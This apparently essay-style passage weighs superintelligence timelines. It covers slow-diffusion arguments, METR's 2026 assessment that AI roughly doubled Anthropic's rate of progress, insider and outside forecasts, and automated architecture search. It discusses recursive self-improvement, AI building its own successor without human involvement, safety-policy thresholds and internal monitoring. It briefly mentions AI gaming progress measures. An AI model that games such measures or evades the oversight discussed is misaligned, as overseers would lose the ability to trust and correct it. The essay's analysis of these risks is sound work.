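Dinner conversation is weak evidence, and 1960s computers couldn't have done much with 100,000 characters. Still, doubt plausibly caused part of the delay and hardware the rest. Laboratories now believe in scaling, but they could be just as wrong about something else, such as the value of an approach that looks hopeless.

This case covers roughly the right lag, from an idea to a system that works well, but its end point was chosen in hindsight rather than set as a goal in the 1980s. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, became the usual end point because of what followed, although it was only slightly ahead of the contest's trend. The date would be later if the story ended with LSTM translation systems, and earlier if it ended with the first networks that could read handwritten digits.

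### Why diffusion could hold back ability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They separate invention, which produces new methods such as LLMs, from innovation, which turns those methods into useful products. Individual people and companies then start using a product (adoption), and its use spreads more widely (diffusion).

Much of their evidence concerns the later stages. They reviewed about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about people, for example by predicting crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

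They write that their case for slow effects holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they add that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their "decades" is therefore not a forecast of how long a new architecture would take to mature. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI might affect the economy gradually at first and still turn out to be unlike earlier technologies.

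Crawford also predicts a transition lasting decades in The Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), but his main example, the steam engine, is partly an example of a technology maturing. Newcomen's engine produced only a back-and-forth motion, which could pump water but not turn a mill. It used so much fuel that it was economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. James Watt and others made the engine more efficient and able to turn machinery, and high-pressure steam later made engines small enough for locomotives.

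Steam engines never became light enough to work on most farms without damaging the soil. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, and tractors became common only with the internal combustion engine. Crawford calls this change a "platform shift". The sceptics predict a similar shift in AI, in which the established design keeps improving but can't do one important job, and a new design can.

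One reader asked Crawford what would count as the end of the AI transition, which his essay doesn't specify. Another argued that news of an invention now spreads in hours and that AI may help people innovate. Crawford agreed in the comments at The Roots of Progress that both were reasons to expect a faster transition this time, but he still expected it to take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow diffusion could also limit what AI is able to do, because systems will have to learn some valuable skills by doing real work, and people will let them do that work only after they have become reliable. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved within a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but each round had to take place on real roads and at a scale that was safe for the current version, and the whole process took more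 than two decades.

Office work has a similar problem, because much of what experienced employees know isn't written down. A system may have to learn it separately in each company, and companies may refuse to share their data. Learning something new about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, and there is a limit to how fast anyone should run them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that AI can reach superintelligence just by improving its own design. They also consider superintelligence, as usually defined, incoherent or impossible.

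Slow practice is a problem mainly for work like running a drug company, not for mathematics or programming. The slowest fields could determine when superintelligence arrives if it means beating the best people at nearly everything, but they might hardly matter if it means enormous ability at AI research, which consists partly of programming.

Developers can also shorten the loop. Every car in a fleet can use what the others have learned, which human drivers can't do, and simulation can replace some practice on the road. A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far fewer rounds. The sceptics say today's AI lacks this ability, so a breakthrough that supplied it would also weaken the argument from slow practice.

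### Using the past without copying its dates

The causes of past delays are more useful than their lengths, because we can check whether each cause applies to a particular invention. One cause is a lack of money. After the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858, it took eight years to get a second one working, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support.

| Cause of delay | Past example | When it would delay a new architecture |
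|---|---|---|
| A necessary part comes from another field | Light engines for aeroplanes | It needs a chip that nobody makes |
| Everything around it needs rebuilding | Factories with a central shaft | It can't use existing data centres and software |
| Early versions are weak or wasteful | Newcomen's steam engine | It does worse than transformers at every size a laboratory will pay to test |
| People lose interest or money | The second transatlantic cable | LLMs keep earning money and take up the research budget |
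| Practice is slow or dangerous | Self-driving cars | The missing skill needs months of real work to learn |

A successor would avoid most of these delays if it runs on existing chips, does well in small tests and learns from data that laboratories already have. If it needs new hardware and years of practice in real companies, it could face several of them, some one after another. The historical record therefore supports wide uncertainty about how long a successor would take to mature, including a substantial chance that it would take less than ten years.

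The history of other technologies can't supply a date for superintelligence. Suppose somebody finds the missing breakthrough in 2031. Adding the seven years the bomb took gives 2038, adding the 22-year average formative phase of an energy technology gives 2053, and adding the 45-year average adoption lag across countries gives 2076. The adoption lag is the wrong measure, and choosing between the other two requires knowing what the invention is and what it depends on. By the time anyone knows that, experiments with the invention itself will be better evidence than the history of other technologies.

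## Why do laboratory researchers expect faster progress?

Laboratory researchers expect faster progress mainly because AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had improved its models about twice as fast over the past year as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. But the estimate mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the public version of the report.

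### What insiders predict

Most insiders' dates are for automating AI research, not for superintelligence. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI can't yet do this, "but it may be capable of it in the near future", as quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*.

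Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence.

In these statements, OpenAI, Amodei and Clark commit themselves to very different things. OpenAI's date is a target, which a company may deliberately make ambitious. Amodei's prediction, worded with "may" and "near future," could hardly turn out to be wrong. Clark gave probabilities, which leave a 40 percent chance that AI will still need human help to build its successor after 2028.

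An AI that can build its successor might still be far from superintelligent, because it could be excellent at machine learning but mediocre at law or medicine. Insiders who expect automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence have to assume that each generation of AI will speed up work on the next.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests whether that has started. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

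Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data it saw. The data included test scores for unreleased models, the computation used for training, the efficiency of algorithms over time, headcount, the amount of code written and internal documents about research that AI did alone. The interviews did not cover the most sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR considered relevant.

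METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that its own researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

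METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models. The summary therefore comes from a fairly independent group that saw the data, but we can't check how METR drew its conclusions from that data.

### Twice as fast at what?

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100 percent. Epoch AI's index combines many tests by giving each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D:

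expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The number s measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models connect the tests.

Since October 2025, the index values of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

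That interval doesn't cover every reasonable way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternatives gave estimates from 1.1, which is barely a speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that the speed-up is about twofold, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

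Much of the case depends on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi observes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure because it added the newer, unreleased models.

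The index also favours tasks that a computer can mark, which METR lists among the reasons its estimate may be too high. METR also gives reasons the estimate may be too low, for instance that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

Another difficulty is that an increase from ten points a year to nineteen means progress is 1.9 times as fast only if a point on the scale represents the same improvement for a strong model as for a weak one. The formula makes points comparable in terms of test scores, but equal gains in points may not be equal steps towards superintelligence.

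### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2, so without AI, Anthropic would be moving only 1.2 times as fast as before.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers other possible causes of the speed-up that began in late 2025, such as a wave of hiring, a large new dataset or a single big discovery. Any of these could have started it, but they don't easily explain why it has lasted. METR agrees that other causes probably played a large part at the start. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent, so that figure is much weaker public evidence than the index.

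Earlier in 2026, the main evidence for a speed-up was one big jump in Anthropic's scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Anthropic might have caught up with its rivals or trained an unusually large model. Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Todd doubted another possible explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive.

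METR's later data weaken the idea that one large model explains the speedup, because the next three models continued the faster trend. The data don't rule out that Anthropic was catching up. METR says the company's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a doubling of that rate less impressive.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it studied, and attributed this to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore speed up progress without AI doing any research. But METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the first year of reasoning models, so their arrival can't fully explain what happened afterwards.

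People still direct the research. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

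### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls, people using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that figure with Mythos 5.

METR considers these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little thought, and speeding up one employee's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. They were using much weaker systems, but the result shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

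In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full report.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If compute used to supply only a third, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.
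2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computers. If the two matter equally, and the computers available for experiments grow no faster than before, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the same pace takes more and more work. Her rough guess is that researchers now have to be about ten times as fast.

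The result is close to the 12 in the polls, but it depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work counts for two-thirds of the output and experiments for one-third, tripling the output takes about 5 times as much work. If the shares are reversed, it takes 27 times as much.

The amount of code gives another estimate. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also at METR, put this figure into several economic models and concluded that AI coding tools had at least doubled each researcher's useful output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Researchers may also be writing programs that they wouldn't have bothered with when code took more work to write, in which case the value of the code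 has grown much less than eightfold.

### Why short dates need more than a doubling

Doing research at a constant twice the old speed would not bring superintelligence very close. Suppose it needs 15 more years of progress at the old rate, the original argument's total. The table shows how long that would take if the speed-up applied to all the necessary work, including the search for a new architecture, where its effect is uncertain.

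| Speed of progress | Time for 15 years of work at the old rate |
|---|---|
| Old rate throughout | 15 years |
| Twice the old rate for one year, then the old rate | 14 years |
| Twice the old rate throughout | 7.5 years |
| Twice the old rate now, doubling every two years | 3.7 years |
| Twice the old rate now, doubling every year | 2.6 years |

So people who expect superintelligence within two or three years must be assuming either that the speed-up will keep growing or that much less work remains. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation, in which each gain in speed brings the next one sooner, gives superintelligence within a year.

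METR did not make that forecast, but it found no sign that algorithms, data or compute would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk that progress will speed up again. It changed its mind several times about what the obstacles were as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of these obstacles, so outsiders can't judge the evidence that matters most for the last two rows of the table.

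### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for this kind of speed-up. According to Cotra, a model crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic plans to monitor AI use inside the company more closely and make its models harder to steal before the threshold is reached.

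In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also said, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

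METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the November assessment as showing that Anthropic has now crossed it. In its stock market prospectus, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

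An earlier report had problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small and coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the models of the time was very low.

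Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Todd, as quoted by Zvi, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. A share that starts near zero can also grow very fast at first and never get near 100 percent, and the last few tasks may need the most judgement.

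McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap. He promised a company report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress and where Anthropic stands relative to its policy. That report would be most useful if it included some of the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's.

### OpenAI's measurements and Naam's objection

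OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to step in.

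The technology writer Ramez Naam argued that month that the rate of progress had not kept climbing. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* made a broader case using data from inside OpenAI and Google. It criticizes the time horizon, a measure that METR made popular. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. Forecasters have extended the trend and predicted that AI will soon do tasks that take people years.

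Naam replies that tests of this kind contain only tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed, so they leave out much of what makes real work hard. In OpenAI's own data, horizons are much shorter for real tasks. From June to October 2026, the horizons for real tasks at 80 percent success grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's trend. They also fell further behind the projections in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which superintelligence arrives within a few years.

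In METR's assessment, the Anthropic models that finished training between July and October continued the faster trend, so the claim that progress has not sped up looks wrong for that company. But the assessment measures well-specified tasks, which Naam says give a misleading picture, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's models improved twice as fast at messy work. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

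Both findings could be correct. Anthropic may have moved ahead of OpenAI, or models may be getting better at tests faster than at everything else. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the length of the longest real tasks its internal models can finish without help, measured the same way as OpenAI's data.

### What outside forecasters expect

Outside panels give much later dates, though for different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 and got a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, was 2047. AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers gave 2042.

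| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning | March 2028 (target) |
| AI Impacts' survey | Median answer of AI researchers on human-level AI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 |

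The institute defines AGI as AI that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. A single occupation that is hard to automate could therefore delay the arrival of AGI by years. AI could automate its own development in 2028 and still not be AGI by this definition.

The definition probably doesn't explain all of the 20-year gap. If AI could do all AI research by 2028, and if this sped up progress as much as insiders expect, it is hard to see why AI would need until 2050 to learn nursing management or commercial law. Most of the panel must doubt either that research will be automated so soon or that automating it will speed up everything else. The panel also answered before METR published its assessment, so 2050 may no longer be their estimate.

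The AI Futures Project is independent of the laboratories but much closer to their view. Zvi estimates that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the project's *AI 2027* scenario. Cotra thinks METR's findings imply shorter timelines than even the project's forecasters had expected.

### Who has been right so far?

Insiders have predicted progress too early, as critics would expect. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after the later deadline, Anthropic said AI was writing over 80 percent of its own code, and Anthropic is surely far ahead of most companies. Readers of a blog by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued about how to check the prediction, since the share is less meaningful if AI writes a lot of low-value code. Amodei was wrong about the date, but the change he predicted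 largely happened at Anthropic within about a year.

OpenAI did better, by its own account. In October 2025 it set a goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026, and that September it announced that it had succeeded, though it had chosen the goal, the test and the examiner itself.

Outsiders have often been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi, who adds that METR's team did not expect a substantial speed-up either. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, though a figure as low as 1.3 would not surprise METR. In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from about 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

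But forecasters who expected very fast progress have also been wrong. If Naam's figures are right, *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's trend have already overestimated what AI can do in OpenAI's daily work. Those errors were about real tasks, while most of the outsiders' errors were about test scores or the pace of research. A few years of forecasts aren't enough to establish which kind of error is the better guide for predicting superintelligence.

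### What insiders know and what they gain

Insiders can see things that other people can't, because they have used models that the public won't get for months and can run them with far more compute. In METR's assessment, the evidence for a speed-up is stronger when the unreleased models are included, which suggests that this access matters.

They also have money at stake. When a company warns the public that its product might soon build its own successor, it is also telling investors that the product is extraordinary. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Eleven days later, Amodei announced in his essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. According to techtrenches.dev, nobody outside the company could verify either the original date or the delay. The shares rose about 7 percent that morning, but index funds also had to buy them that day,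 so the essay may have had little to do with the rise.

Commercial interest doesn't always favour exaggeration. Crossing the threshold in its own policy would put pressure on Anthropic to improve its security and would invite regulation. METR says the company's public report in August understated the speed-up. A false statement in a prospectus also carries legal risk. But companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, so "may imminently meet" is weaker evidence than it sounds.

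Selection bias is harder to correct for. People who think superintelligence is fifty years away are less likely to join a laboratory trying to build it, or to stay there. Agreement among the staff is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among randomly chosen researchers. METR's staff also chose to work on AI risk, but they had not expected a large speed-up and changed their minds after seeing the data, so their conclusion is more persuasive than another forecast from Anthropic would be.

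Insiders are more credible on how fast their models are improving now than on when superintelligence will arrive. They can measure the current pace, and METR has partly confirmed it. To predict when superintelligence will arrive, they have to guess how long the speed-up will last and whether it will spread to work that computers can't grade, and their access gives them much less of an advantage there.

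## Can AI systems speed up the search for a new architecture?

AI systems can probably shorten the search for a new architecture, because they already write code, run small experiments and connect published ideas much faster than people do. How much depends on how large a model has to be before a good design clearly outperforms others. If small models are enough, AI could get through years of searching in months, but if it takes very large models, most new ideas will have to wait until there is enough computing power to test them.

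### Why Patel expects superintelligence by 2030

Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November he wrote that he expects it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI systems will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps months. They would then make so much progress in one year that AI would soon overtake experts in every other field.

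He bases this on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions worth a million dollars each. Patel credits the models' great persistence and superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

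The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there is little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel accepts this, but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks these abilities matter less in machine learning. Mathematicians want to understand things, so proving one obscure conjecture after another is of limited use to them. An AI lab mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, and deep learning has needed little new theory in the past 15 years. AI could therefore be very valuable for working through thousands of dull possibilities.

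The speed of the work also matters. Patel estimates, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person. At that speed, an AI working all 168 hours of the week would do about 42 times as much as a person working 40 hours, close to Patel's figure of 50. But this measures the amount of work, not the number of discoveries it produces. Patel also reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026, but those figures don't measure discoveries either.

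Cindy Wu, a critic on X, objected that somebody first has to define a measure of progress that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures exist, such as a model's error on text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how quickly a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that improvements in AI tend to carry over to new tasks, as the transformer did from translation to other text and to images.

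His answer is convincing for systems that predict text, but weaker for a design like JEPA, which predicts summaries that its own encoders produce. Nobody can compare its error directly with an LLM's, so an automated search for lower next-word error would never choose JEPA, even if LeCun is right about it. The video game measure would be fairer, but it can only rank designs that somebody has developed far enough to play.

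### Could somebody have invented the transformer in 2015?

Patel gives the transformer as an example of an architecture that a tireless combiner of ideas could have found. Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, and has long been working on a blog post to explain how.

The publication dates partly support this. End-to-end memory networks, a March 2015 design for answering questions about short stories, came surprisingly close to the transformer. The network turned each sentence into two lists of numbers, one to compare with the question and one to take information from, much like the transformer's keys and values. It used the softmax to weigh the sentences, repeated the process several times, and marked the order of words. It read the story without a recurrent network.

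| Part of the transformer | Earlier use | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Translation with recurrent networks | September 2014 |
| Adam, the optimiser | Training neural networks in general | December 2014 |
| Separate keys and values, repeated attention, marked word order | Memory networks | March 2015 |
| Skip connections in their present form | Image recognition | December 2015 |
| Self-attention | A modified LSTM for reading text | January 2016 |
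| Layer normalisation | Mainly recurrent networks | July 2016 |

In June 2015, two years before the transformer paper, the architecture's last three parts did not yet exist. Researchers had rough substitutes for two of them, an earlier kind of skip connection and another method of normalisation, but they would have had to invent self-attention. By January 2016 only layer normalisation was missing, so the dates support a delay of about a year and a half better than one of two years.

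Slow computers did not cause the delay. By Vaswani and colleagues' estimates, the K40, a processor on sale since 2013, was about 40 percent as fast as the ones they used. Eight K40s would therefore have taken about 31 hours instead of 12 to train the smaller model and nine days to train the larger one, although their smaller memory would have been inconvenient.

Doubt may have caused some of the delay. *Neuron Makers*, a narrative account of the period, describes Uszkoreit repeatedly telling colleagues, some of whom wished he would stop, that a model didn't need to read the words of a sentence in order. An automated researcher could have tried the idea overnight without persuading anyone.

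*You Could’ve Invented Transformers*, a proposal for a tutorial on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, shows how the design could follow from a series of small repairs:

1. Start by counting which words tend to follow which. This fails for combinations that never occurred in the training text.
2. Give each word a list of numbers, so that what the model learns about "queen" also helps with "king".
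3. Let a neural network learn those lists, and slide it along the text so that it recognises the same pattern anywhere.
4. Let every word influence every other word, with fixed weights for each pair of positions.
5. Make the weights depend on the words themselves. This leads to queries, keys and values.
6. Add information about word order, then split the attention into several heads.

Gwern calls this sequence an imaginary history and writes that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error, although the result looks almost inevitable when each step solves a problem left by the one before. He says the fifth step, from weights that vary within a small neighbourhood to full self-attention, is the trickiest and isn't obvious. Two of the designs he uses as intermediate steps, dynamic convolutions and MLP-Mixer, came out in 2019 and 2021, so nobody in 2015 could have followed his route.

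Even someone who had found the transformer would not have known what it could do at scale. Gwern notes that one cannot tell from small experiments that a large transformer can learn a task from examples in its prompt. An AI in 2015 might have found the architecture and judged it a modest improvement in translation.

Douglas's claim is therefore plausible as a statement about what was possible, but it is weaker evidence that AI could find the next architecture, because it relies on hindsight. We know which six or seven ideas to look up, while a researcher in 2015 had to pick them out of thousands of papers, most of which led nowhere.

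### Lambert's slower version

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, also expects AI to take over much of the work of building AI, but he doesn't expect an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that an explosion requires models to keep improving their successors, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to lose no efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions, so progress will look more linear than exponential.

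Part of the friction comes from how narrow the automated tasks are. An agent can lower a model's prediction error, but people don't always find the resulting model more useful. Lambert says that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, where a researcher has to improve many things without damaging others. He doubts that agents good at raising one score will be good at this.

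He also doubts that more agents will help for long. A researcher gets a lot out of three or four agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. Copies of one model also tend to suggest similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then

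overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If s is 50, Patel's figure, speeding up half of the work makes the whole less than twice as fast. Speeding up 90 percent of it makes the whole 8.5 times as fast, and infinitely fast agents could raise that only to 10.

A reader of Interconnects asked whether this friction is permanent or temporary. Amdahl's law can't be used to settle the question, because p rises whenever AI learns to do another part of the job. If p reached 99 percent, the same agents would make research 34 times as fast. Another reader suggested that much of research might turn into tasks that are easy to check, which agents could then do in huge numbers.

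In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, published in October, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at engineering large computer clusters within a few years. He also thinks it reasonable to predict that AI will automate pretraining research in two to three years, "at least in architecture and data selection to serve our current class of models". But he doesn't think easier experiments will make models "dramatically different in nature".

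Lambert and Patel roughly agree on when AI will be able to tune and redesign transformers, but they disagree about whether the same systems will find a different architecture. In his earlier essay, Lambert worried that AI would make the industry extremely good at improving its current methods without producing the paradigm shifts that continual learning or world models might need.

Lambert's precedent is AutoML, which tried to automate the design of networks during his PhD, from 2017 to 2022. People were very excited about it, but it never changed his job. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because AutoML programs mostly searched options that people had laid out in advance. An LLM can read the literature and write code for a component that nobody had listed, and Lambert expects language models to achieve more than AutoML did.

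A better argument against automated search is that if it keeps only changes that help immediately, it can't reach a design that starts out worse than the transformer and overtakes it later. But laboratories have already replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in some models, one useful step at a time. A program could do the same and eventually arrive at a new architecture.

### What automated searches have found

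The published results are mostly on Lambert's side so far, since automated searches have improved existing designs without producing a successor to the transformer.

Google's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, uses a language model to suggest changes to a program. A computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that this made a matrix multiplication routine in Gemini 23 percent faster and cut training time by 1 percent. The two figures are consistent if the routine took up about 5 percent of training time, since running it 1.23 times as fast saves 19 percent of that. The faster routine still performs the same operation.

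An older Google project, Primer (2021), changed the architecture itself. It started from a transformer and used simulated evolution, in which a program makes random changes and keeps the models that train best. The search found two helpful changes, which were squaring the output of one simple function and mixing each word's query, key and value with those of its neighbours. The team reported that with both changes, a model with 500 million parameters needed about a quarter of the training compute. The gain was worthwhile, but the improved model was still a transformer.

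*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a July 2025 paper by a Chinese team, makes the boldest claim. Its title refers to the Go program that beat the world's best players with moves no human expected. The team's system, ASI-Arch, used language models to propose designs, write the code, run the training and analyse the results. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 hours of processor time, the team reported 106 new designs that did better than the human designs they were compared with. The team also found that the number of successful designs rose steadily with the amount of computation used, and called this a scaling law for discovery.

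Critics said the title greatly overstated the results. All the designs were forms of linear attention, which people had already invented. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and their advantages were small. When a program tries 1,773 designs, some will beat the baseline by luck. The team retested promising designs in larger models, which makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't show how the designs would perform at the scale of a frontier model.

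Each experiment took about 11 processor-hours on average. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second assumed earlier for a modern processor, that is at most 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, fewer than training the larger 2017 transformer took. ASI-Arch is therefore good evidence that AI can run the whole cycle of small experiments without people, but it provides only very weak evidence that AI can recognise a design whose advantage appears only in large models.

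In 2026 Karpathy let an agent work for one night on a GPT-2 training setup that he had tuned by hand for months. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found adjustments he had missed, including some that interacted in ways a person would easily overlook. He concluded that researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever results can be scored objectively, but he doesn't expect the gains to carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

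These experiments tested whether AI can improve a design, which is easier than finding a new kind of design. A more informative test would be to train a model only on text from before mid-2015, give it a few processors and a translation task, and see whether it invents something like the transformer. The training runs for the translation task would need little compute, but building a capable researcher from such old text while keeping out later knowledge would be hard. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

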